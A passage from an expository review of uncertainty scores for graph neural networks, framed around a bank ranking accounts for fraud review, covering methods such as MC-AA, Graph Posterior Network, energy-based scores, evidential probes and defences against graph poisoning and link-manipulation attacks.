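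$$\tfrac12\,p_i(1-p_i)\,s_i^2\,\text{Var}(\epsilon)$$

In a linear network, $s_i$ is the same for every node, so the score ranks nodes the same way softmax confidence does. In a real network, $s_i$ varies, and MC-AA adds information about how sensitive each prediction is to its input. A larger $\epsilon_{\max}$ can push the confident error across the boundary, but it will also push correctly labelled accounts at the same distance across it. Alarab and Prakoonwit acknowledge that catching more of the confident errors this way makes other measures worse.

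Their first experiment used Elliptic, a dataset of Bitcoin transactions in 49 time steps, with 42,019 transactions labelled as licit and 4,545 as illicit. They trained on the first 34 steps and tested on the last 15, which resembles the bank's daily task. MC-AA had an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.80 for detecting errors, while MC dropout with 50 passes and two other methods reached at most 0.75. However, the classifier was an ordinary neural network, not a GNN, though some of its features summarise neighbouring transactions. They also chose $\epsilon_{\max}$ to maximise this AUC on validation data.

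Alarab and Prakoonwit (2022), in *Uncertainty estimation based adversarial attack in multi-class classification*, tested MC-AA on Cora with six types of GNN. It was generally competitive but did poorly with LEConv. With seven classes, shifting a node away from its predicted class may never move it into another one. They then reduced the task to two classes, the class with the most errors against all the rest, and MC-AA reached an AUC of 0.889 with LEConv. This is the best Cora figure they report, but it can't be compared with the 0.796 of a plain GCN on the full seven-class task. They also chose the easier task after MC-AA had done poorly on the original one.

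A third paper, *Uncertainty estimation-based adversarial attacks* (Alarab and Prakoonwit, 2023), applied GNNs to Elliptic and a GitHub graph, both with two classes, and again found that MC-AA outperformed the other uncertainty methods. The first two papers include no plain softmax score among their baselines. A bank would most want to see MC-AA compared with softmax confidence, because softmax confidence is one of the factors in the MC-AA score and beat MC dropout in the tests of Zhao and colleagues. Until someone runs that comparison, MC-AA's lead over dropout is weak evidence that probing the input improves on a single ordinary prediction.

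### Choosing which nodes to check first

Software engineers have studied nearly the same question under the name test prioritisation. They can label only a limited number of nodes, so they want to start with those a trained network most likely got wrong. *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for choosing these nodes on eight graphs. The methods included plain softmax entropy and the entropy of predictions averaged over ten dropout passes.

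Their measure is easier to translate into investigators' time than the AUROC. If the network makes $F$ errors and the bank reviews the $b$ most uncertain nodes, the measure is the number of errors found divided by the smaller of $b$ and $F$, averaged over values of $b$ from $F/10$ to $F$. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the network's error rate.

Plain entropy beat dropout entropy in 16 of 25 combinations of graph and network. The exceptions have a pattern:

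| Graphs | Combinations | Plain entropy ahead | Average change from using dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (Ogbn-products, Reddit, Flickr) | 12 | 9 | −0.9 points |
| Citation (Cora, Citeseer, PubMed) | 9 | 7 | −1.1 points |
| Heterophilic (Roman-empire, Amazon-ratings) | 4 | 0 | +1.8 points |

On the two heterophilic graphs, where linked nodes tend to have different labels, dropout did better in all four combinations, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. Two graphs are too few to establish a rule. But fraudsters who deal mainly with honest victims would produce a graph of this kind, so a bank facing such fraud has some reason to try dropout.

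On the large graphs, ranking nodes by the margin instead of entropy made more difference than dropout. With a single pass, it improved the result by 2.6 points on average and by nine in the best case. The margin was less reliable on the small graphs. With a GCN on PubMed, it scored only 50.7%, against 78.3% for entropy.

Yang and colleagues' own method, GraphRank, learns the ranking from known errors. It trains a classifier to predict whether the GNN got a node wrong, using labelled nodes that the GNN did not train on. The classifier's inputs include the GNN's probabilities, both kinds of entropy, the node's number of links, the predictions of a second network that ignores the graph, and the averages of all these over the node's neighbours. After each tenth of the budget, the classifier retrains on the newly labelled nodes. GraphRank beat plain entropy in all 25 combinations, with 75.4% against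 66.1% for a GCN on Cora.

Some of this advantage comes from the labels. On Ogbn-products, a graph of 2.4 million products, one type of GNN scored 63.6% with entropy, 74.2% with GraphRank trained once, and 82.6% with GraphRank when it was retrained as new labels arrived. A bank's investigators produce such labels every day, so the advantage is realistic, but an uncertainty score alone doesn't provide it. The inputs are also informative, because misclassified nodes tended to have fewer links and more misclassified neighbours, which a score based on one node's probabilities can reflect only indirectly.

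The ten dropout passes took 430 seconds on Ogbn-products and 13 on Flickr, a graph of 89,250 images. A bank with millions of accounts could accept a seven-minute run. However, 27 of the 31 comparisons across the two studies used graphs that were not heterophilic, and plain entropy gave a better ranking than the dropout passes in 22 of those 27. For finding ordinary errors on a homophilous graph, one pass with dropout switched off is the better default. Temperature scaling barely altered which nodes to reject in the tests by Tae and colleagues, so it doesn't change that choice much.

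### Errors that nobody planned

The errors in all these experiments arose naturally, and many fell on nodes with conflicting evidence, which explains why entropy and dissonance did well. Nobody had tried to alter a node to make its uncertainty low, so the AUROCs don't estimate how well these measures would detect errors if someone did.

If the account with nine units of evidence for each class belongs to a fraudster, an investigator would probably see it, because its dissonance is 0.9. Suppose the fraudster then buys links to honest customers, and the network counts them as 27 more units of evidence for "honest". The probability of "honest" rises from 50% to 79%, dissonance falls from 0.9 to 0.38, and vacuity falls from 0.10 to 0.04. By all three measures, the network is now more confident in the wrong label, and the account moves down the investigators' list.

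## Can corrupted and unfamiliar nodes be detected? Experiments with shifted data

A bank's network will meet accounts unlike any it trained on, such as those from the new country, and records that a software fault has garbled. Researchers imitate these cases by making some nodes of a benchmark graph unfamiliar and measuring how well an uncertainty score separates them from the rest. Nobody picks the changes to fool the network. Three designs are common:

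- **Left-out classes.** The researchers remove some classes from training and later test on them. This resembles a type of customer for which the bank has no labelled examples. The network mislabels every such node.
- **Noisy features.** In most citation graphs the word features are zeros and ones. Bernoulli noise sets each of them to one with probability 0.5. Gaussian noise replaces them with draws from a bell curve, including fractions and negative numbers that never occur in the real data. The label may still be right, because the neighbours are informative.
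- **Unusual links.** The network trains on nodes whose neighbours mostly share their label, and the test nodes are those whose neighbours mostly don't. Other versions use nodes on the edge of the graph, or move links at random.

### Evidence that spreads along links

Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Posterior Network*, ran the first broad benchmark of this kind, with 13 baselines on eight graphs. They began with three axioms for how uncertainty should behave on a homophilous graph:

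1. Without links, a prediction depends only on the node's own features, and the uncertainty rises as those features become less like the training data.
2. If a node's neighbours have more certain evidence, the node's epistemic uncertainty falls.
3. If a node's neighbours are ambiguous or conflict with each other, its aleatoric uncertainty rises.

Their model, Graph Posterior Network (GPN), satisfies these axioms by counting evidence. A small network turns the features of node $v$ into a short vector $z_v$. A density model then estimates how common such vectors are in each class $c$, and a fixed budget $N$ converts the density into a count. GPN averages the counts over the graph and adds one to each class:

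$$\beta_c(v)=N\,P(z_v\mid c)\,P(c),\qquad \alpha_c(v)=1+\sum_u \Pi_{vu}\,\beta_c(u)$$

The weights $\Pi_{vu}$ come from personalised PageRank, a random walk that keeps returning to node $v$. They depend only on the links, are generally larger for nearby nodes and sum to one. The counts determine the class probabilities as in the evidence-based network of Zhao and colleagues. GPN's epistemic score ranks nodes exactly as vacuity does.

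Suppose an account has four partners, and the account and its partners each get a weight of 0.2. An ordinary account has 50 units of evidence from its own features.

| Account | Own evidence | Evidence of each partner | Evidence after spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Garbled record, ordinary partners | 0 | 50 | 40 |
| New country, but the record happens to look familiar | 50 | 0 | 10 |

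The evidence from an account's own features is enough to detect the garbled record but not the new-country account. After spreading, the new-country account is detectable, but the garbled record looks nearly ordinary. Spreading therefore helps detect unfamiliar nodes that link to each other, as nodes of a left-out class do in a homophilous graph, but makes it harder to detect a corrupted node whose neighbors are normal.

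The benchmark shows this pattern clearly. The scores below are AUROCs for telling unfamiliar nodes from ordinary ones, using each method's epistemic score:

| Graph and change | MC dropout | Ensemble of 10 networks | GPN, own features | GPN, after spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, left-out classes | 0.717 | 0.742 | 0.810 | 0.863 |
| Cora-ML, Bernoulli noise | 0.504 | 0.568 | 0.895 | 0.552 |
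| Cora-ML, Gaussian noise | 0.711 | 0.649 | 1.000 | 0.565 |
| Amazon Photo, left-out classes | 0.701 | 0.885 | 0.766 | 0.920 |
| Amazon Photo, Bernoulli noise | 0.550 | 0.560 | 0.752 | 0.605 |
| Amazon Photo, Gaussian noise | 0.667 | 0.690 | 1.000 | 0.619 |
| OGBN-Arxiv, left-out classes | 0.642 | 0.708 | 0.622 | 0.748 |
| OGBN-Arxiv, Bernoulli noise | 0.506 | 0.474 | 0.931 | 0.558 |
| OGBN-Arxiv, Gaussian noise | 0.629 | 0.664 | 0.955 | 0.559 |

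Spreading the evidence in GPN raised the AUROC for detecting nodes from left-out classes by 5 to 15 points, but lowered it for nodes with noisy features by 15 to 43 points. A bank using GPN would want to watch the scores from both before and after spreading.

The low scores after spreading are less serious than they look. GPN gives a garbled record almost no evidence of its own, so the neighbours determine the label. It still classified 82% of the Cora-ML nodes with Gaussian noise correctly, so reviewing those accounts would remove few errors, although the records would still need repair. The GCN with dropout classified only 18% of the same nodes correctly, so its AUROC of 0.711 means that it missed many real errors. With Bernoulli noise, the same GCN classified 78% of the noisy nodes correctly, so even a perfect noise detector would mostly have flagged correct labels.

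With MC dropout, the variance between passes was worse than the confidence of the averaged prediction at detecting nodes from left-out classes on all three graphs (0.717 against 0.813 on Cora-ML). It was better at detecting nodes with Gaussian noise, again on all three (0.711 against 0.405). The variance can therefore add information that confidence lacks, at least when the features are grossly wrong.

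GPN's own-feature score also flagged nodes that were unusual without being artificially corrupted. Some of the Cora-ML papers with the least evidence had an "abstract" that was only a report number and a date. The score after spreading flagged a different group, with 78 of its 100 most uncertain nodes lying outside the graph's largest connected component.

### When the links change

Stadler and colleagues also moved a growing share of the edges, up to 99%, at random or with DICE. Average aleatoric uncertainty rose for every model, as the third axiom requires, while GPN's average epistemic uncertainty stayed constant.

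They consider the constant average reasonable, and it follows from the design. If every account has 50 units of evidence, a weighted average of any set of partners is also 50, however wrong the links are. GPN's epistemic score can therefore flag a link to a strange account, but a false link between two ordinary accounts leaves it unchanged. The aleatoric score changes only if the new partner's evidence conflicts with the rest.

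Even the rise in aleatoric uncertainty is of limited use to a bank, because investigators can't tell from an average over the whole graph which accounts to examine.

### Energy scores

GPN requires the bank to train a new network. Energy scores need only the logits of the network it already has. For logits $z_{ic}$, the energy of node $i$ is

$$E_i=-\ln\sum_c e^{z_{ic}}$$

and high energy means high uncertainty. Take an account with logits of 2 for "fraudulent" and 0 for "honest", and another with −3 and −5. Softmax gives both a confidence of 88%, because only the difference between the logits matters. The energies are −2.13 and 2.87, so the second account counts as much less familiar. One can read $e^{-E_i}$ as an unnormalised estimate of how common such an input is.

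Treating low energy as a sign of a familiar input is optimistic, because ordinary training doesn't enforce that link. Adding the same number to all of a node's logits shifts its energy by that amount but leaves its softmax output and cross-entropy loss unchanged. Any such link is therefore a by-product of training.

Far from the training data, uncertainty scores can rank nodes in the wrong order. In *Graph Posterior Network*, the energy score of a GCN had an AUROC of 0.003 for detecting nodes with Gaussian noise on Cora-ML, which means it rated almost every noisy node as less uncertain than almost every clean one.

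*Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann, 2024) explains why a network with ReLU activations can become more certain as an input moves away from the data. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the features. An input that keeps moving in a fixed direction eventually enters an unbounded region and stays there, so each logit then changes linearly with distance. If even one logit rises, the energy falls without limit and certainty keeps growing.

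Avoiding this would require all the logits to fall. If each were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance would be $(1/2)^C$ for $C$ classes, which is 1 in 4 for the bank's two classes and 1 in 128 for Cora-ML's seven. Fuchsgruber and colleagues expect the chance to be even lower for trained networks, since training rewards a large logit for one of the classes.

Gaussian noise moves a node a long way in feature space. A typical Cora-ML document contains about 50 of the 2,879 recorded words, so its feature vector has a length of about 7 before any rescaling. With Gaussian noise, the length is about 54. Distance alone doesn't explain how well the energy detects noise, though, because Bernoulli noise also gives a large length, about 38, and the energy's AUROC in that case was 0.663, above chance.

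These results are consistent with the finding that GNNs tend to be underconfident. That finding concerns nodes similar to the training data, and a network can be underconfident on those nodes while being severely overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

### Spreading energy: GNNSafe and GEBM

GNNSafe, a method from 2023, smooths the energy over the graph. It repeatedly mixes each node's energy with that of its neighbours, so a cluster of unfamiliar accounts keeps high energy while an isolated one loses it to the surroundings. Fuchsgruber and colleagues wanted one score that works for clusters, single nodes and odd neighbourhoods alike. Their graph energy-based model (GEBM) combines three energies:

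$$E^{\text{ind}}=-\ln\sum_c e^{z_c},\qquad E^{\text{local}}=-\ln\sum_c e^{P(z_c)},\qquad E^{\text{group}}=-P\Bigl(\ln\sum_c e^{z_c}\Bigr)$$

Here $P$ is the smoothing over links. The independent energy uses no links. The group energy reduces each node to one number and then smooths these numbers, much as GNNSafe does. The local energy smooths each class's logits separately before combining them, which preserves disagreement between neighbours.

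Suppose smoothing averages an account with its only partner. The account has logits of 4 and 0, and the partner has 0 and 4. Each has an energy of −4.02, so the group energy is also −4.02. The averaged logits are 2 and 2, which gives a local energy of −2.69. If both had logits of 4 and 0, the group and local energies would both be −4.02, so the conflict raises only the local energy.

GEBM treats conflict among neighbours as epistemic uncertainty, whereas GPN's third axiom treats it as aleatoric. Either choice is defensible, but a bank that wants to find accounts with unexpected partners needs to know which of its scores responds to them.

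GEBM also corrects the energy far from the data, with a Gaussian penalty for each class:

$$\hat E_{ic}=-z_{ic}-\gamma\ln\mathcal N(z_{ic}\mid\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$$

The mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ come from the training nodes of class $c$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose honest training accounts have an "honest" logit of about 5 with a variance of 4, and $\gamma$ is 1. Ignoring a constant, an account with a logit of 6 gets an energy of $-6+1/8\approx-5.9$, while one with a logit of 100 gets $-100+95^2/8\approx1{,}028$. The penalty grows with the square of the logit, so it eventually outweighs the logit itself. In their experiments, Fuchsgruber and colleagues applied the Gaussian to the last hidden layer instead of the logits and simply added the three energies.

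### How the scores compare

Fuchsgruber and colleagues tested seven kinds of shift on eight graphs. They removed the unfamiliar nodes and their links from training, just as a bank would have to train its model without the new accounts it will later score. Stadler and colleagues had instead kept the nodes of the left-out classes in the training graph, without labels. The table shows the AUROCs on Cora-ML, using epistemic scores unless marked otherwise. HEAT is an energy method from image research that needs extra training.

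| Method | Left-out classes | Bernoulli noise | Gaussian noise | Few neighbours with the same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one pass (aleatoric) | 0.897 | 0.599 | 0.317 | 0.713 |
| DropEdge (edge dropout) | 0.730 | 0.688 | 0.578 | 0.545 |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 0.739 | 0.641 | 0.527 | 0.685 |
| GPN, after spreading | 0.881 | 0.524 | 0.555 | 0.515 |
| Plain energy | 0.899 | 0.586 | 0.257 | 0.712 |
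| HEAT | 0.871 | 0.644 | 0.760 | 0.700 |
| GNNSafe | 0.916 | 0.534 | 0.353 | 0.731 |
| GEBM | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.864 | 0.767 |

GEBM has the best or joint best figure in every column and the best average rank on all eight graphs. It takes less than a second to fit.

For left-out classes, the softmax entropy of one ordinary pass is two points behind GEBM, level with plain energy, and 17 points ahead of DropEdge's epistemic score, which takes 50 passes. On Amazon Photo the gap to GEBM is wider, 0.746 against 0.836, and GPN leads with 0.873. If the accounts in the new country amount to a missing class, the softmax entropy the bank already has may detect many of them.

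GEBM has a large lead on noisy features, partly because of how the test was designed. Half of all nodes received noise, so a clean node with five neighbours had only a 3% chance that all five were clean too. A GCN therefore mixes noise into almost every node's logits, which makes clean nodes hard to tell from noisy ones. GEBM avoids this by computing its logits with the links removed and adding the graph afterwards. The comparison also leaves out GPN's score from a node's own features and uses only its score after spreading, because it includes only one score per method. When Stadler and colleagues tested the own-features score on the same graph, it had an AUROC of 1.000 for Gaussian noise, though they added noise to one node at a time.

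MC dropout did worst, and its results look suspicious. On a version of Cora-ML that replaces the word lists with embeddings from a language model, the mutual information of 50 dropout passes had an AUROC of about 0.50 on every shift. The entropy averaged over the same passes reached 0.866 for one choice of left-out classes and 0.702 for nodes with few similar neighbours. Identical passes would produce a constant 0.50, so dropout may not have been active at prediction time. This is only a guess from the numbers, but it is a reason not to count the result heavily against the method. The variance scores that Stadler and colleagues measured, between 0.50 and 0.72, are safer evidence.

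GEBM was not among the best at flagging nodes on the periphery of the graph. Fuchsgruber and colleagues reasonably question whether a score should flag a node merely for having few links, although Yang and colleagues found that misclassified nodes tend to have fewer links.

The type of network matters more. In a separate comparison of architectures on Cora-ML, GEBM detected Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 0.866 on a GCN, 0.765 on a graph attention network, 0.547 on GraphSAGE and 0.536 on GIN. The last two scores are still higher than those of plain energy, but they are close to chance. A bank that runs GraphSAGE therefore cannot rely on the GCN result. A bank whose fraudsters deal mainly with honest victims cannot rely on it either, because GEBM and GPN both assume homophily, and smoothing on a heterophilic graph would make ordinary accounts look strange.

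### Evidential probes

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks*, add evidence counts to a GNN without retraining it. They freeze the network and fit a small second network, the probe, to its hidden representations. For each node the probe outputs one number, the total evidence $e_i$. With $C$ classes and the frozen network's probabilities $p_{ic}$,

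$$\alpha_{ic}=(C+e_i)\,p_{ic} $$

Vacuity falls as $e_i$ rises, while the predicted labels and their confidence stay exactly as they were.

The difficulty is that the probe never trains on labelled examples of unfamiliar nodes. With the standard evidential loss alone, it tends to assign high evidence everywhere. Yu and colleagues add two penalties. One encourages the probe to keep the classes apart in its hidden layer. The other uses the frozen network's confidence $r_i$ as a stand-in for familiarity. For evidence between 0 and 100 it equals

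$$(100-e_i)^2+\frac{1-r_i}{r_i}\,e_i^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $e_i=100\,r_i$. The penalty pulls an account with 95% confidence towards 95 units of evidence, and one with 55% confidence towards 55. On its own, it would make vacuity rank nodes exactly as softmax confidence does. Anything the probe adds to softmax confidence has to come from the hidden representations, the other parts of the loss, or an optional step that spreads the evidence or vacuity over links.

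The regularised probe had the best average performance at detecting OOD nodes. It ranked first or second in 60 of 150 comparisons, and at least two other methods did better in the other 90. A probe looks like a reasonable choice for a bank that can't predict what kind of unfamiliar account will turn up, but less so for a bank that can.

Yu and colleagues also report the best average for misclassification detection. Their aleatoric score is the highest class probability, which the probe takes unchanged from the frozen network. If that score detects more errors than a retrained evidential network does, the advantage comes from the ordinary GNN, not the probe.

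### Scores for strange nodes are weaker on ordinary errors

Fuchsgruber and colleagues found aleatoric scores more effective than epistemic ones at catching misclassified nodes, and GEBM is no exception. They leave it to the network's softmax entropy to find ordinary errors. Stadler and colleagues had seen the same on unaltered graphs, and their figures allow another check on MC dropout. The AUROCs are for separating wrong labels from right ones:

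| Graph | GCN confidence, one pass | MC dropout, averaged confidence | MC dropout, variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 0.810 | 0.814 | 0.655 |
| Citeseer | 0.746 | 0.748 | 0.641 |
| PubMed | 0.812 | 0.805 | 0.727 |
| Amazon Computers | 0.821 | 0.827 | 0.720 |
| Amazon Photo | 0.879 | 0.895 | 0.785 |
| Coauthor-CS | 0.895 | 0.885 | 0.790 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 0.929 | 0.923 | 0.899 |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 0.779 | 0.781 | 0.717 |

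The variance between passes did worse than confidence on every graph. Averaging the passes was slightly better than a single pass on five graphs and slightly worse on three, with a mean difference of about 0.1 points. These results are more favorable to dropout than those of Zhao and colleagues, but the bank still gains little from running ten passes.

So a bank needs at least two scores. It can use softmax confidence or entropy to catch ordinary errors, and a score such as GEBM or GPN's own-feature evidence to catch records that don't resemble the training data. To combine them into one list, the bank would have to decide how many reviews to allocate to each.

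### How strange is the noise?

Counting words would detect Bernoulli noise better than most of these methods. No Cora-ML document contains more than 176 of the 2,879 recorded words, while a node with Bernoulli noise contains about 1,440. Flagging every node with more than 176 words therefore separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, compared with 0.945 for GEBM and 0.641 for the ensemble.

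GEBM's results on three graphs follow the size of the distortion:

| Graph | Average words per node | Expected words after Bernoulli noise | GEBM AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor-CS | 60 | 3,403 | 0.995 |
| Cora-ML | 50 | 1,440 | 0.945 |
| Amazon Photo | 259 | 373 | 0.642 |

Three graphs are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in other ways too. But on Amazon Photo, where the noise produces a plausible number of words, the best method in the comparison did not do much better than chance.

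Fuchsgruber and colleagues also tested a subtler kind of noise on Cora-ML, in which each word appears as often as it does in the real data. The word count then looks normal, and only the combinations of words are wrong. GEBM's AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.771, and GNNSafe's was 0.569.

These tests are a good guide to accidental faults, such as a broken import or a scrambled column. A bank should catch many of these with simple range checks before any GNN runs. Even the subtler noise is random, and most random combinations of words are unusual. A fraudster, however, can deliberately look normal by copying the age, country and transfer sizes of a real honest customer, so that all the features and their combinations already appear in the network's training data, and can then choose which links to buy.

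## Do attacked nodes stand out? Experiments on attacked graphs

The made-up example of edge dropout showed that removing links at random can reveal a fraud that depends on a single purchased link, but rarely one that depends on several. The following arithmetic is not from a study either. It adds true links that compete with the false ones.

Suppose a fraudulent account has three true links to other fraudulent accounts and some false links to honest customers. On each pass, the model drops each link with probability one half and labels the account by majority vote among its remaining neighbors.

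| False links | Passes with the right label | Passes with the wrong label | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 6% | 25% |
| 4 | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 98.2% | 1.4% |

With one false link, the full graph gives the right label, though the passes disagree somewhat. With four, the label is wrong and the passes disagree, so a dropout score would probably flag the account. With twelve, the label is still wrong, but the passes almost all agree. The score therefore rises as the attack begins to work, then falls as more false links are added.

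If the passes drop weights instead of links, the false links remain in every pass, so each node keeps the same neighbors and only the processing of their features varies.

A clean account with mixed neighbours can get the same result as an attacked one. For example, an honest shop with three honest and four fraudulent partners also gets 23%, 50% and 27%.

### Using uncertainty to repair predictions

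Researchers have mostly used uncertainty to keep GNNs accurate under attack, not to list suspicious nodes. Several defences give more weight to nodes with low uncertainty, which reduces the effect of an attack, according to a survey by Wang and colleagues. This works only if attacked nodes tend to be uncertain. Robust GCN, a 2019 defence by Zhu, Zhang, Cui and Zhu, assumes that they are, according to *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (2018), a survey later extended to cover it. Robust GCN represents each node by a bell curve instead of a fixed vector and gives less weight to neighbours with a large variance.

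Feng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-aware Attention Graph Neural Network for Defending Adversarial Attacks*, brought MC dropout into this line of work with a defence called UAG. It computes two uncertainties for each node. One is the variance of the node's predictions over dropout passes, and the other is an estimate of its diversity, meaning the number of different labels among the nodes within two links. They chose diversity because attacks such as DICE usually raise it. In their tests, accuracy fell as diversity rose on clean graphs as well as attacked ones, so high diversity doesn't distinguish an attack from a naturally mixed neighbourhood.

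UAG turns each uncertainty $U_u$ into a weight for node $u$ and gives a link the smaller weight of its two ends:

$$a_u=e^{-\zeta U_u},\qquad \zeta=\alpha e^{-\beta R},\qquad w_{uv}=\min(a_u,a_v)$$

Here $R$ is the interquartile range of the uncertainties over the whole graph, and Feng and colleagues set $\alpha=15$ and $\beta=2.5$. If $R$ is 0.1, an account with an uncertainty of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.56, and one with 0.2 gets 0.10. A link between them has a weight of 0.10, so the more uncertain account has little influence on the other.

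UAG helps the attacked account itself less. If this account is more uncertain than all its partners, every message it receives, including its own, has the same weight of 0.10. In the last layer, this divides all its logits by about ten, which lowers its confidence but doesn't change the predicted class for the same incoming messages. By this formula, UAG mainly protects other accounts from the attacked one, which was its stated aim, but the bank also needs the attacked account's own label.

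On Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, UAG kept a higher accuracy than Robust GCN under random added links, DICE and Metattack. Using both uncertainties usually worked better than using either alone. Two details weaken the case that UAG succeeds by finding the attacked nodes:

- Feng and colleagues computed the diversity values for training from the clean graph. A bank whose graph was poisoned before training would not have one.
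- When they gave links fixed weights instead, lower weights preserved more accuracy under attack. Part of UAG's gain may therefore come from relying less on links in general.

### A second network that ignores the links

*Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* (Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias, 2021) uses MC dropout to weight nodes during training. Its method, UM-GNN, trains an ordinary GCN together with a second network that takes only node features as input. The second network learns to imitate the GCN's predictions, and the weight of each node depends on the entropy of the GCN's averaged dropout passes. After training, only the second network makes predictions, so changing the links at that stage has no effect.

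Shanthamallu and colleagues explain that nodes with low uncertainty should count for more, but their printed formula does the opposite. For a node with entropy $u_i$, the weight is

$$\beta_i\propto e^{-\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\ln\frac{1}{1+u_i}$$

which makes it proportional to $1+u_i$. An account split evenly between two classes, with an entropy of 0.693, would count 1.69 times as much as a certain one. This may be a sign error in print. With the sign reversed, the account would count 0.59 times as much. Even a completely undecided node on Cora, with seven classes, would keep about a third of the weight of a certain one. Such mild weighting may contribute little, and Shanthamallu and colleagues report no comparison with equal weights.

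The method as a whole did well against targeted attacks. Shanthamallu and colleagues chose 100 test nodes that a GCN had classified correctly and attacked each with FGA, allowing as many changes as the node had links. FGA, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) explain in *DeepRobust*, repeatedly changes the link that most increases the attacker's objective, judging by its gradient. The shares of target nodes that each network misclassified after the attack were:

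| Network | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 78% | 73% |
| Graph attention network | 71% | 74% |
| Robust GCN | 73% | 76% |
| UM-GNN | 21% | 23% |

Robust GCN did slightly better than a plain GCN on Cora and slightly worse on Citeseer. Shanthamallu and colleagues suggest that Robust GCN's uncertainty estimates are poor because they start from an arbitrary prior and are uncalibrated.

UM-GNN's lead was much smaller against attacks on the whole graph. Its accuracy was three to five points higher than that of the other networks under Metattack, and one to two points higher under PGD, another gradient-based attack. A network trained on features alone reached only 55.1% accuracy on Cora and 46.5% on Citeseer, so UM-GNN depends on what it learns from the GCN. It also needs informative features. If a fraudster copies an honest customer's features, the second network has no other information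 for recognising the fraud.

A bank could flag for review every account that the two networks label differently. Shanthamallu and colleagues did not measure how well this would find attacked nodes.

### Treating the graph itself as uncertain

An earlier method, introduced by Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2018) in *Bayesian graph convolutional neural networks for semi-supervised classification*, models uncertainty about the links more directly. It treats the observed graph as one random draw from a family of possible graphs. In this family, nodes belong to communities, and links are more likely within a community than between communities. The Bayesian GCN fits the family to the observed graph, draws new graphs from it, runs MC dropout on each, and averages the predictions. Unlike edge dropout, it can add links missing from the observed graph.

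The test used 40 target nodes for each network, all of which the network had classified correctly. Before training, the attack removed $(d+2)/2$ neighbours from a node with $d$ links and added the same number with different labels. This is severe on a sparse graph because an account with two partners loses both and gets two false ones, and dropping links cannot restore the true partners.

| Graph and network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Margin before | Margin after |
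|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 85.6% | 55.5% | 0.557 | 0.152 |
| Cora, Bayesian GCN | 86.5% | 69.5% | 0.616 | 0.387 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 88.5% | 43.0% | 0.448 | 0.014 |
| Citeseer, Bayesian GCN | 87.0% | 66.5% | 0.507 | 0.335 |

The accuracy before the attack is below 100% because the table comes from new training runs. The two networks had partly different targets, sharing at least 20 of the 40, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the Bayesian GCN lost 17 percentage points of accuracy on Cora, compared with 30 for the plain GCN.

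The margin here is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. The average can be near zero, like the GCN's 0.014 on Citeseer, even if the network is confident in every prediction. With two classes, for example, a network that is right with 90% confidence on half the targets and wrong with 90% confidence on the other half has an average margin of zero. The bank couldn't compute this margin, because it requires the true label.

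Zhang and colleagues also looked at individual links in the clean graphs. Of the 50 observed links in each graph that were least likely under their model, 39 in Cora and 42 in Citeseer either joined nodes with different labels or involved a node with fewer than two links. Such a model could therefore help investigators find suspicious links, but it would also flag honest accounts with few partners.

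*Hierarchical Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Network* (2025) also tries to limit the influence of unreliable neighbours. It learns uncertainties for nodes, clusters of nodes and the whole graph, and uses them with feature similarity to weight messages. The results for these defences call for some caution, because researchers tested nearly all GNN defences against attacks that were not adapted to the defence, as *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* points out.

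### Why accuracy does not measure detection

Higher accuracy under attack is useful to the bank, but it doesn't show whether the remaining errors have high uncertainty. Suppose an attack targets 100 accounts. One network still labels 70 of them correctly, but assigns 99% confidence to each of its 30 errors. Another labels only 45 correctly, but all 55 errors have lower confidence than any of its correct predictions. The second network gives investigators a much better list of accounts to check, because sorting by confidence puts all its errors first.

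Feng and colleagues come closest to measuring how well dropout detects attacked nodes. They found that accuracy fell as their dropout variance rose, which supports using the variance to rank predictions. But this result doesn't show what share of attacked nodes a threshold would catch, or how many clean nodes it would flag. Stadler and colleagues' tests with moved links don't show this either, because they averaged uncertainty over the whole graph.

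No published work appears to report an AUROC for detecting attacked nodes with MC dropout on a GNN. The main works that use dropout as a defence report accuracy, misclassification rates or margins instead. The experiment would take little compute. One could attack some of the nodes, run the dropout passes, and compute one AUROC for attacked nodes and another for wrong labels. Repeating this with different numbers of false links would show whether the score falls again as the attack gets stronger, as it does in the arithmetic above.

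Plain confidence is somewhat related to how vulnerable a node is to attack. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) groups nodes by how hard it is to change their predictions. A GCN was both less accurate and less confident on the easily attacked nodes, so low confidence can help a bank identify accounts that need protection. However, the GCN was overconfident on the most easily attacked nodes and underconfident on the more robust ones, so its confidence understates the difference in accuracy between them. Low confidence also doesn't show whether a node has already been attacked, only that it may be easy to attack.

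### Detecting conflict among neighbours

Other researchers have built detectors specifically for attacked nodes. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Topology Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, start from the observation that an attacked node usually has two groups of neighbours, one supporting its original label and the other supporting the attacker's. Their detector, DetectA, works as follows:

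1. Train a simplified GCN without non-linear steps on the graph, which may already be under attack.
2. For each neighbour of an account, take the class probabilities based on that neighbour's own features. Add those of nodes on short random walks from the neighbour, with less weight for later steps.
3. Measure how much the resulting values differ among the account's neighbours, along the direction in which they vary most.

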